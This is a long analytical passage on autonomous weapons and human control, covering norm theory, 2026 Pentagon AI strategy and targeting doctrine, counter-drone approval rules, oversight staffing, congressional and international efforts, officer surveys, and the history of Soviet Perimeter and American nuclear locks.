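In a 2018 article, *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that practice can change a rule before anyone debates it. The two international relations scholars developed the argument in a 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. Scholars in their field usually explain norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, as the result of campaigners and governments debating in public until enough states accept a standard. Bode and Huelss think that engineers, officers and crews also set standards, mostly out of public view, when they design, test and operate weapons.

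Fundamental norms, such as the protection of civilians, differ from procedural norms, which are standards for carrying out a task. A crew that checks targets the same way every day comes to regard that as the proper way. If the check becomes slightly less thorough each year, the procedural norm can eventually contradict a fundamental one, although nobody chose that result.

Bode and Huelss's main example is air defence. As missiles and aircraft became faster, engineers automated the tracking of targets, then much of their identification and ranking, and in some modes the firing. Instead of assessing targets themselves, crews came to supervise a machine that had already done so. Armed forces got used to this, and few governments objected. Many countries already had such defences when diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. If Bode and Huelss are right, these weapons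 had lowered the accepted standard of human control before the diplomats tried to define it.

Bode and Tom Watts collected much of the evidence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems and several accidents. They argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening in the sky, and have time to question its output. Crews often did not meet these conditions. The Patriot accidents of 2003 fit this argument well. The *Vincennes* fits less well, because the ship's system correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, and the crew misread this and took the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Even so, misreading a correct display also shows a limited understanding of the system.

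This is good evidence that air-defence crews had little control, but weaker evidence that their habits changed what governments accept elsewhere. People can do something for forty years and still think of it as an exception. Directive 3000.09 treats automatic defences as an exception, and exempts them from senior review only when they fire at equipment. If the general standard had already fallen to the level of Phalanx, the Pentagon would hardly have needed the exemption. Bode and Huelss could reply that exempting a practice makes it respectable, and people who favour more autonomy, such as Horowitz, do often mention how long navies have used Phalanx. But if both silence and exemptions count as acceptance, it is hard to say what evidence would refute their theory.

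Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, offers a different explanation of why the United States develops autonomous weapons while opposition to them grows abroad. He argues that the norms in international institutions conflict with those among people who work on security. In his account, the Pentagon and the diplomats were following different standards, so the Pentagon need not have lowered a standard they once shared.

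Practice can also be stricter than the written rule. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that policy obliged the military to keep a human in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy did not require this. His mistake supports the idea that everyday beliefs about a rule matter as much as its text, although here they protected human control. But a norm that rests on a misunderstanding is easy to remove, because the Pentagon would only need to explain its policy more clearly.

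### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed a strategy on 9 January 2026 to make the Department of War an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). In it, he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment. AI researchers normally use the word for whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, and compromising on that in a weapon would be serious. But he may have meant something looser, such as agreement among offices.

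Much of the memo concerns office software, data and computing power, and using a chatbot to draft a report does not loosen human control of weapons. Other parts are closer to combat. One of the memo's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Hegseth also wanted the department to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them in weapons or targeting software.

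The memo does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It leaves Directive 3000.09 unchanged, but orders the department's chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new strategy.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Three months later the Joint Staff revised the doctrine that describes how American forces choose targets. It did not publish the text, and the change became known only when Bloomberg saw a copy in June. According to NDTV, which carried the report, a new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from being in the loop to being on the loop.

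That shift changes what happens when the person runs out of time. Suppose software proposes 40 strikes in an hour and an officer can examine only 30 of them. The other ten don't happen if a person has to start each attack, but they go ahead unexamined if the software starts the attacks and the officer may only stop them.

The doctrine does not necessarily refer to strikes, since an action could also be an order for a drone to take another photograph. But the same chapter contains the forecast about completely autonomous systems, and the whole publication is about deciding what to hit.

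The doctrine also urges the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the military needs clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any. An appendix on the history of automated targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for attacks whatever tools they use. The revision also gives more attention to preventing civilian harm. Some targeting experts hope that software could help, for example by comparing a proposed target with Google Maps and flagging any mismatch for a person to check.

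The Pentagon denied that it had given up human control. Its spokesman promised that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions and told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". That can be true despite Phalanx, which does not learn from data and so may not count as AI. But the disputed chapter is about the future, which this statement about current AI does not cover. The Pentagon can also decide which decisions count as critical.

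### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

In early June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House memorandum also calls for a classified annex. The deadline for the update passed in early September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text presumably remains in force. Officials may have finished an update without publishing it, as the Joint Staff did with its targeting doctrine.

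The memorandum requires the new version to respect the chain of command and to fit the president's wider AI policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a human on the loop would meet that definition, and so might one that a commander could only withdraw after it had made a mistake. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central phrase of the current directive. The Pentagon could still keep the phrase, since nothing in the memorandum conflicts with it.

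The 2023 revision of the directive is a reason to be cautious about predicting the effects of the next one. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) wrote that the Pentagon had revised the directive to get autonomous weapons into service faster. An analysis in Lawfare instead welcomed the revision for balancing speed with safety and making clear which weapons needed closer scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted much tighter limits, but agreed with Lawfare that the new text did not differ radically from the old. The next revision may also be modest, although this time the president has told the drafters which direction to take.

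### New meanings for "responsible" and "semi-autonomous"

Since 2021 the Pentagon has had six tenets for "responsible AI", which stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Hegseth's January memo defines the term differently, in a section whose heading includes "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". There it means models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The section does not mention oversight or monitoring.

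Hegseth did not cancel the older tenets, and auditors were still using them as a standard in the autumn. But the newest guidance uses "responsible AI" to mean something different. The section also orders officials to include the words "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services within 180 days. This removes limits that suppliers had set themselves, an issue over which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out.

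A change in classification can affect a weapon more directly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they could act fully autonomously. Only policy keeps a person in charge of them. The policy works as long as commanders follow it, but they can reverse it with an order, whereas adding autonomy to a weapon that lacks it would take months of engineering.

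How makers describe a locked function may also affect who reviews the weapon. Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. If a drone's software can search for tanks by itself but that function is locked, its makers could call the function a mode and ask for the review, or call it an unused capability and skip the review. No public case shows someone unlocking such a weapon without approval, but this would be hard for outsiders to detect.

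### The board that can waive requirements

Hegseth's January memo set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the official responsible for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by law and refer other obstacles to more senior officials for a quick decision. Hegseth listed limits on data sharing, security approvals, contracting rules, and testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He asked officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", seven weeks before the war with Iran began.

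Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not a law, so the board might be able to waive it. The directive's own waiver does not cover testing or the clause on human judgment, but the memo sets no such limit on the board. The board could not waive the realistic testing that Congress requires for major weapons programmes, but many small drones never become major programmes.

The board could use this waiver power to weaken human control of an autonomous weapon, but nothing published so far shows that it has. It may spend its meetings on more ordinary obstacles, such as an office that takes a year to approve software another office already uses.

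### Counter-drone approvals

Approval has sped up most clearly for weapons that shoot down or jam drones. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that tells officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks. The memo followed a rise in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. Hegseth promised that "self-imposed restrictions" would no longer hold up the defence against drones. In a January speech about AI, quoted by Air University, he had similarly said that barriers such as testing were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

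The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the department's announcement, which describes the main changes:

- Lawyers should generally finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need.
- Officials should give interim or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
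- An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing and send the explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the defense secretary's office.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. This is sensible because a base without defences is also in danger, and reviewers who count only the harm their approval might cause will be too cautious.

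But the memo also makes refusing more work than approving. An official with doubts can sign an interim approval, but to refuse, they must write a justification and send it to a task force whose job is to get these weapons into use. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The new version also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser before they reach the department's top lawyers. It removes a sentence about coordinating pre-fielding reviews with a senior lawyer for unmanned systems. Vincent could not find out why, and the change may only correct an error about who is responsible for what.

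Some of the extra approvals will be good ones that used to be held up. The risk is that officials can interpret "material" in different ways. A software update might change which objects a system recognises, and someone has to decide whether that makes it a new system. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes to an autonomous weapon's software, but the counter-drone memo gives officials a reason to call the change minor.

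The memo leaves the rules on how troops use counter-drone weapons unchanged, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law or endanger the public. Most of these weapons attack machines, so they are among the easiest autonomous weapons to justify. The memo's direct effect on human control is therefore probably small. The approach could matter more if the Pentagon extended it to drones that attack people, because a reviewer's refusal might then be the last chance to question who chooses the target.

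### Too few people to check

A review is only as good as the people available to do it. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The auditors surveyed one official from each project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a repost of an NPR report, gives the main results:

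| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once in use | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

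Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. A careful team should identify risks, so the first row is not a bad sign in itself. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules. The ten projects are about 3% of the total, too few to estimate how common these problems are. A project can neglect a tenet and still leave every decision to attack to a person.

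The staffing figure is more worrying because it covers the whole division, which helps teach project teams about the tenets. Three people for more than 300 projects means over 100 projects each, and officials told the auditors that better access to experts would help them use AI responsibly. According to the GAO, the Pentagon had authorised ten posts in 2023 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to deal with the shortage and clarify the oversight office's duties, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

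The Pentagon's independent testing office has shrunk as well, after Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts there in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes an earlier GAO report, published on 30 June 2026, which found that the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. The GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track meant to get new weapons into use sooner, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to watch more of them.

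The services still test their own weapons, and Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic trials of autonomous ones, but there are now fewer testers who do not work for the service that wants the weapon. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams before the strike on Minab had a similar effect. Officials did not have to change any rule on human control in either case.

### Rivals and enthusiasm

Officials gave different reasons for these changes, and some fit military necessity better than others.

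| Change | Reason officials gave | Signs of attraction |
|---|---|---|
| January AI strategy | A race with adversaries | Strong: the department measures use as a sign of success |
| April targeting doctrine | Faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI | Weak: the revision took years and includes warnings |
| June presidential memorandum | Competitors already use AI and autonomous technology | Some: it treats slow adoption as a fault in itself |
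| Counter-drone memo | Drones over American bases | Weak: the threat is plain |
| Unfilled responsible AI posts | None reported | Unclear: thrift or indifference could also explain them |

The January strategy is the best evidence of attraction to AI because of how it distributes money. It makes the use of AI and its effect on missions a main basis for funding AI projects. It also provides for a budget review of any military exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". An officer who tries AI in an exercise, finds it useless and drops it the next year could therefore lose funding for a sound military judgment, because the strategy would still favor using AI even where it had not helped.

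Hegseth could answer that the services will neglect unfamiliar machines unless someone forces them to experiment, and the Air Force's treatment of its drones is a good example. Such pressure may be the only way to find out whether AI helps, but the exercises would then need to be able to show that it does not.

The references to rivals are also vague. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum names a country or a weapon that the United States has to match. Trump's one specific accusation in the memorandum is that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true, it could be a reason to prepare for fast attacks by machines, but it is a weaker reason to copy the rivals' lack of oversight, since a country may be better off if its enemy's weapons often hit the wrong target. Trump himself promised to combine faster adoption with rigorous oversight.

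### The Senate's limits on autonomous weapons

Congress could write some limits into law so that the Pentagon could not change them on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with the first detailed rules on autonomous weapons that the committee has tried to make law. The Arms Control Association reports that the rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and also draw on one by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), dealt only with human judgment in the use of force. The Republican majority accepted the combined text, so it had support from both parties.

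The bill would keep the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment but give it more content. Autonomous weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way for people to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The bill would also make the Pentagon's existing review process a legal requirement and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using AI or autonomous technology to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would forbid using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States.

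These rules would have two practical advantages over the current directive. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because it can set aside only requirements that do not come from a law. The records would also help investigators, who now have to work from wreckage after an ambiguous attack.

The requirement for a way to end an attack would probably cause the most argument. If it means that a person must be able to call the weapon back, Horowitz's imagined missile could not meet it, because that missile searches for its target after the radio link has failed. A timer that ends the search might count, depending on how lawyers read the text. The bill also uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which is weaker than control because a court can hold a commander responsible for an attack that he had no chance to stop.

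In the same bill, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and proposes authorising the new command. The bill would also rely on the independent testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The rules may not become law this year. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a July vote to open debate on the bill in the full Senate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own defense bill, which orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. In mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027,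 when the Democrats take over both chambers. Reed, who helped to write the rules, is in line to lead the Senate committee after that.

### Geneva and the US–China statements

International talks have produced less than the Senate committee did. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. More than 120 countries support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called the weapons "morally repugnant", wanted one by 2026. The United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty, and in November 2025 both voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that 156 countries supported.

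In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. Mother Jones reported that the talks in Geneva that month ended with a decision to continue for another two years. The decision imposes no limits in the meantime. If Bode and Huelss are right, the delay will also do harm, because two more years of combat in Ukraine will shape what soldiers regard as normal.

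The United States and China have made narrower promises to each other. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

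Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Voice of America report that month. No written statement from the talks included this. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers both an officer who approves each target and one who watches software start the attacks, as envisioned in the April doctrine. The Pentagon's overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place to specify which one Trump meant.

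## Why many officers and troops want to keep people in control

If governments leave a word like "involved" undefined, officers will largely decide what it means in practice. Many officers don't want to hand lethal decisions to a machine, even where the rules allow it. Military culture led some services to exceed the limits on bombing and submarine warfare, but it also gives officers several reasons to keep a person in charge.

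### Blame, obedience and the warrior ethic

In June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain had been asleep in his cabin, but the Navy still removed him from command because a captain is responsible for whatever his ship does. An officer trained under that rule has a personal reason to distrust a weapon that picks its own targets. If the weapon attacks the wrong people, investigators will turn to whoever launched it, because the military can't court-martial software.

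Commanders also have a legal reason to worry. A commander can be guilty of his troops' war crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did nothing to prevent them. It is hard to say what he should have known about a weapon that learned from data, and he can't defend himself by saying it disobeyed him.

Armies also value obedience, partly because it lets commanders predict what a unit will do when they cannot see it. Commanders dislike unpredictable weapons for the same reason they dislike undisciplined platoons. But obedience doesn't reliably protect human control, since an officer ordered to use an autonomous weapon will usually use it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, calls it a serious problem that officers can approve weapons they don't trust.

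Officers' fear of blame mostly protects their own side. The Air Force charged a pilot who mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan in 2002, killing four, and eventually reprimanded and fined him. The Navy did not punish the captain of the *Vincennes*, whose crew had shot down the Iranian airliner, and later gave him a medal for his time in command. An officer who looked at these cases would worry more about a drone hitting his own infantry than about one hitting a foreign school.

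Many soldiers also hold a warrior ethic, which gives moral weight to two separate things, personal risk and personal judgement. A Reaper pilot in Nevada judges whether to fire but runs no personal risk. Someone who cares mainly about risk will object to that pilot almost as much as to an autonomous weapon. Veterans who protested against a medal for drone operators objected on these grounds. Only the belief in personal judgement directly protects human control, and Ramos relied on it in his example of the child crouching by a road.

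### Ground controllers and drones

The best-known survey of troops' attitudes to unmanned aircraft mostly measured the concern about risk. Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 troops from all the services, including those who call in air strikes close to their own side and observers who help to direct fire (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). According to their earlier article in War on the Rocks, they found respondents at military bases and through veterans' groups and social media, and respondents referred them to others.

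The survey asked whether respondents would prefer a manned or an unmanned aircraft in various situations. When both the aircrew and the ground troops were in great danger, 63% preferred a manned one. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% did. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one manned A-10, an attack plane built to support ground troops, than ten flown remotely. They wanted a pilot who shared some of the danger.

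Every unmanned aircraft in the survey had a human pilot, so respondents were not judging machines that choose targets. They might have trusted such machines even less, but Macdonald and Schneider did not ask about them.

Askonas and Howard, who had directed air strikes in Iraq, objected to the findings in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (2018). They compared the question about the A-10s to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would prefer one horse or ten horseless carriages. They knew of only one case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone had hit American troops, and dozens in which manned aircraft had, although there were more manned aircraft.

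*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by nine officers, several of them drone pilots, compares the survey with what controllers did in battle. It reports that more than 70% of Reaper strikes in the fight for Sirte, in Libya, were "danger close", meaning that friendly troops ran a significant risk of injury and the ground commander had to give explicit permission. Some missiles landed within 25 metres of friendly forces. The paper also criticises the survey's sample. The observers were not qualified to control air strikes, and about half of the Marine controllers were crew from manned aircraft, so they might be expected to prefer those aircraft.

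Controllers at Sirte therefore often did what most respondents had said they would rather not do. The respondents may still have described their feelings accurately. A Reaper's missile has a much smaller blast than the bombs fighters usually carry, so a controller might choose the Reaper for its missile and still wish its pilot were overhead. Anderson and his colleagues also had an interest in making their own aircraft look good. But their figures are a good reason not to assume that people under fire will act on the preferences they state.

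### Surveys about autonomous weapons

In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw many of their generals and admirals. *Trust but Verify*, his summary of the work published by the Modern War Institute, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers. It was a convenience sample, so it does not represent the whole American military.

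Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. A computer randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy and how many civilians died. The officers then rated their trust from one to five. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

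| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers trusted fully autonomous technology less than technology that shared control with a person, and they trusted full autonomy even less when it was used for strikes. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." Another wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it.

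But 0.59 is still above neutral. On the original five-point scale, full autonomy scored roughly 3.4 and shared control roughly 3.7. The officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology with shared control, so they did not want as much human control as possible. The number of civilian deaths affected their answers far more than autonomy did. If a fully autonomous weapon could be shown to kill fewer civilians, many of these officers might accept it.

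Telling the officers, who would have to use the weapons, that China or Russia had adopted the technology made no measurable difference to their trust, even though American leaders often cite rivals as a reason to hurry.

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers were asked about a military technology used in a war, so their answers are probably better evidence about weapons. He concedes that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

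More recent evidence comes from Finland, which has a long border with Russia. Between 2023 and 2025, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on the general staff course, 69% of those invited, for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. One question was whether advanced AI could run precisely limited operations by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. Many officers answered that a human must remain responsible for lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people, which would still allow a good deal of autonomy.

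The officers also answered a question about whether the military should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Their answers changed markedly in autumn 2025, when most wanted to use AI as widely as possible, arguing that limits would only give the enemy an advantage. This change does not show that anyone stopped believing in human control, because the question was not about who decides to kill and each course had different students. Still, fear of an enemy seems to have influenced these Finns more than the Americans in Lushenko's study, who were further from Russia and answered two years earlier.

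### The duty officers of Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that an American nuclear attack would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the American journalist David Hoffman, they considered letting computers alone launch the remaining missiles. They rejected this idea and built Perimeter, a system that kept people involved in the decision to launch.

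The Soviet Perimeter system entered service in 1985, and leaders could switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then check for the flashes, shaking and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, three officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch. If they chose to launch, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, special command missiles would fly high above the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could take off even if their own crews were dead.

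Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few former insiders, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* notes that a well-known account in *Wired* magazine is based on an interview with him at age 72. He was a good witness on the duty officers because, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), he had visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. He was also willing to criticize the system. He thought it was utter stupidity to keep it secret, since it could deter only an enemy who knew about it, and he came to have grave doubts about the weapons he had spent his career on.

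The reasons for rejecting full automation are less certain than the decision itself, because Moscow has not published the design papers. The planners may have believed that officers should make such decisions, or they may simply have feared a malfunction, and either motive would have led to the same design. They had good reason to fear faulty sensors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

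Yarynich and another Soviet expert, Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, told *Wired*, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that Perimeter was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait and check a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. If this flattering but plausible explanation is right, the planners automated one part of the process to give a person more time in another.

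The duty officers would have had very little control in the full sense. Sealed underground and cut off from their leaders, they would have had only sensor readings to rely on and no time to investigate. But they could have refused to launch. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general quoted by the blog Russian Defense Policy, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved. Outsiders cannot check whether officers still make the final decision.

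### Locks on American nuclear weapons

American officers also wanted people to decide on a nuclear launch, but many resisted a device that would have kept the decision with the president. The device, called a permissive action link, is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the code. In December 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe saw American atomic bombs mounted on allied aircraft, with one young American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

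The locks kept allied pilots and thieves from using the weapons, but they also kept American generals from using them until somebody higher up sent the code. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Navy were especially reluctant to accept the locks. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes the underlying conflict as "always" against "never", because officers cared most that a weapon would always work when they had orders to use it, while civilians cared most that it would never work otherwise.

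The officers reasonably argued on military grounds that a Soviet attack might destroy Washington before anyone sent the codes. President Eisenhower had authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. But the locks also took power away from officers, and it is hard to tell how much this made the military argument more attractive to them. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various battlefield nuclear weapons still had no locks, and missile submarines went without a comparable control until the 1990s.

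Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer for the Minuteman, a missile kept in underground silos, writes that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros. The crews knew the code, and their checklist included making sure that the panel was set to it. Robert McNamara, who as defense secretary had considered the locks essential, was outraged when Blair told him about the code decades later.

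The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair's evidence is stronger. He quotes an instruction in a June 1973 technical manual for crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. The checklist from that period has no step for entering another code, but the March 1978 checklist does. The Air Force's statement could still be true in a narrow sense, because no crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war.

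Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who had studied the locks, raised a different objection to an earlier version of Blair's claim. In *The secret code is 00000000*, he pointed out that Blair had confused permissive action links with other controls. A permissive action link blocks the warhead, while the Minuteman panel blocked the launch. The correction matters for the history of the locks, but it does not change who could have launched the missiles.

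Blair's manuals show that the code was set to zeros, but not why. The zeros may have been a deliberate way round McNamara's wishes, or officers may have thought that two people with keys were enough protection. The reason for the change in 1977 is better documented. The missiles got a working lock largely because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. It decided to let one of the two officers in a launch centre sleep during a shift, which left one person awake with the means to launch. To make this safe, the command removed the code from the launch centres and had it sent with the launch order.

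An officer can therefore insist that people control a weapon and still resist control by the people above him. With autonomous weapons, a colonel who would never let a drone choose its own targets might still dislike a law that requires records of every targeting decision or lets someone in Washington switch his weapons off. Lushenko's results count somewhat against this, since the officers in his study trusted AI more when it was regulated, and approval by Congress seemed to raise their trust too. But an officer may well welcome regulation because it can protect him from blame, and still resent a lock, which can only stop him from acting.

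### How the resistance could fade

Officers' resistance to autonomous weapons will probably weaken over the next few decades. This is a prediction, and the evidence for it is thin.

Officers who resist giving up human control could lose influence. Navy strike pilots had enough standing to benefit when the successor to the X-47B became a tanker instead of a bomber. If the services buy fewer crewed aircraft, fewer pilots will reach the committees that decide what a new weapon must do. Officers from the planned career fields for robotics would take some of their places, which could shift the balance of opinion among senior officers even if nobody changed their mind.

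Familiarity could also change minds. The controllers Macdonald and Schneider surveyed had used unmanned aircraft for only about 20% of the strikes they directed. Those with more experience of unmanned aircraft were slightly more likely to prefer them, and those who had more contact with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer them or to have no preference, but neither difference was statistically significant. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), an article by Scharre, predicted that troops would learn to trust drones, and at Sirte many already had. But the troops at Sirte had learned to trust human pilots they could talk to by radio, and autonomous weapons have no pilot for them to talk to.

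Younger officers may begin their careers with more trust in AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers. They trusted AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept technology that misidentified more targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Many of them will spend their careers working with such machines, and Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, expect AI to direct human troops in many future teams. Officers who have taken directions from software for twenty years may be less likely to insist that a person make the final decision.

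But the cadets may have been more trusting because they were 20 years old and had never been responsible for anyone's death. If so, they will grow more cautious as they are promoted. Training could also make them more cautious. West Point made people and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year, and Defense One (2026) suggests that such teaching helped its cadets resist bad advice from AI in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. A few disasters would probably make the cadets cautious faster. Lushenko cites research in which people's trust in AI started high and fell as they saw it make mistakes.

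The cadets of 2023 should begin to reach the war colleges in the 2040s. If they take the same survey then and trust fully autonomous strikes as little as the officers of 2023 did, the difference between cadets and officers came from age and responsibility, and the prediction about a new generation was wrong. By then, though, officers from the new career fields may already have decided which weapons the services buy.

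## How to tell attraction from military necessity

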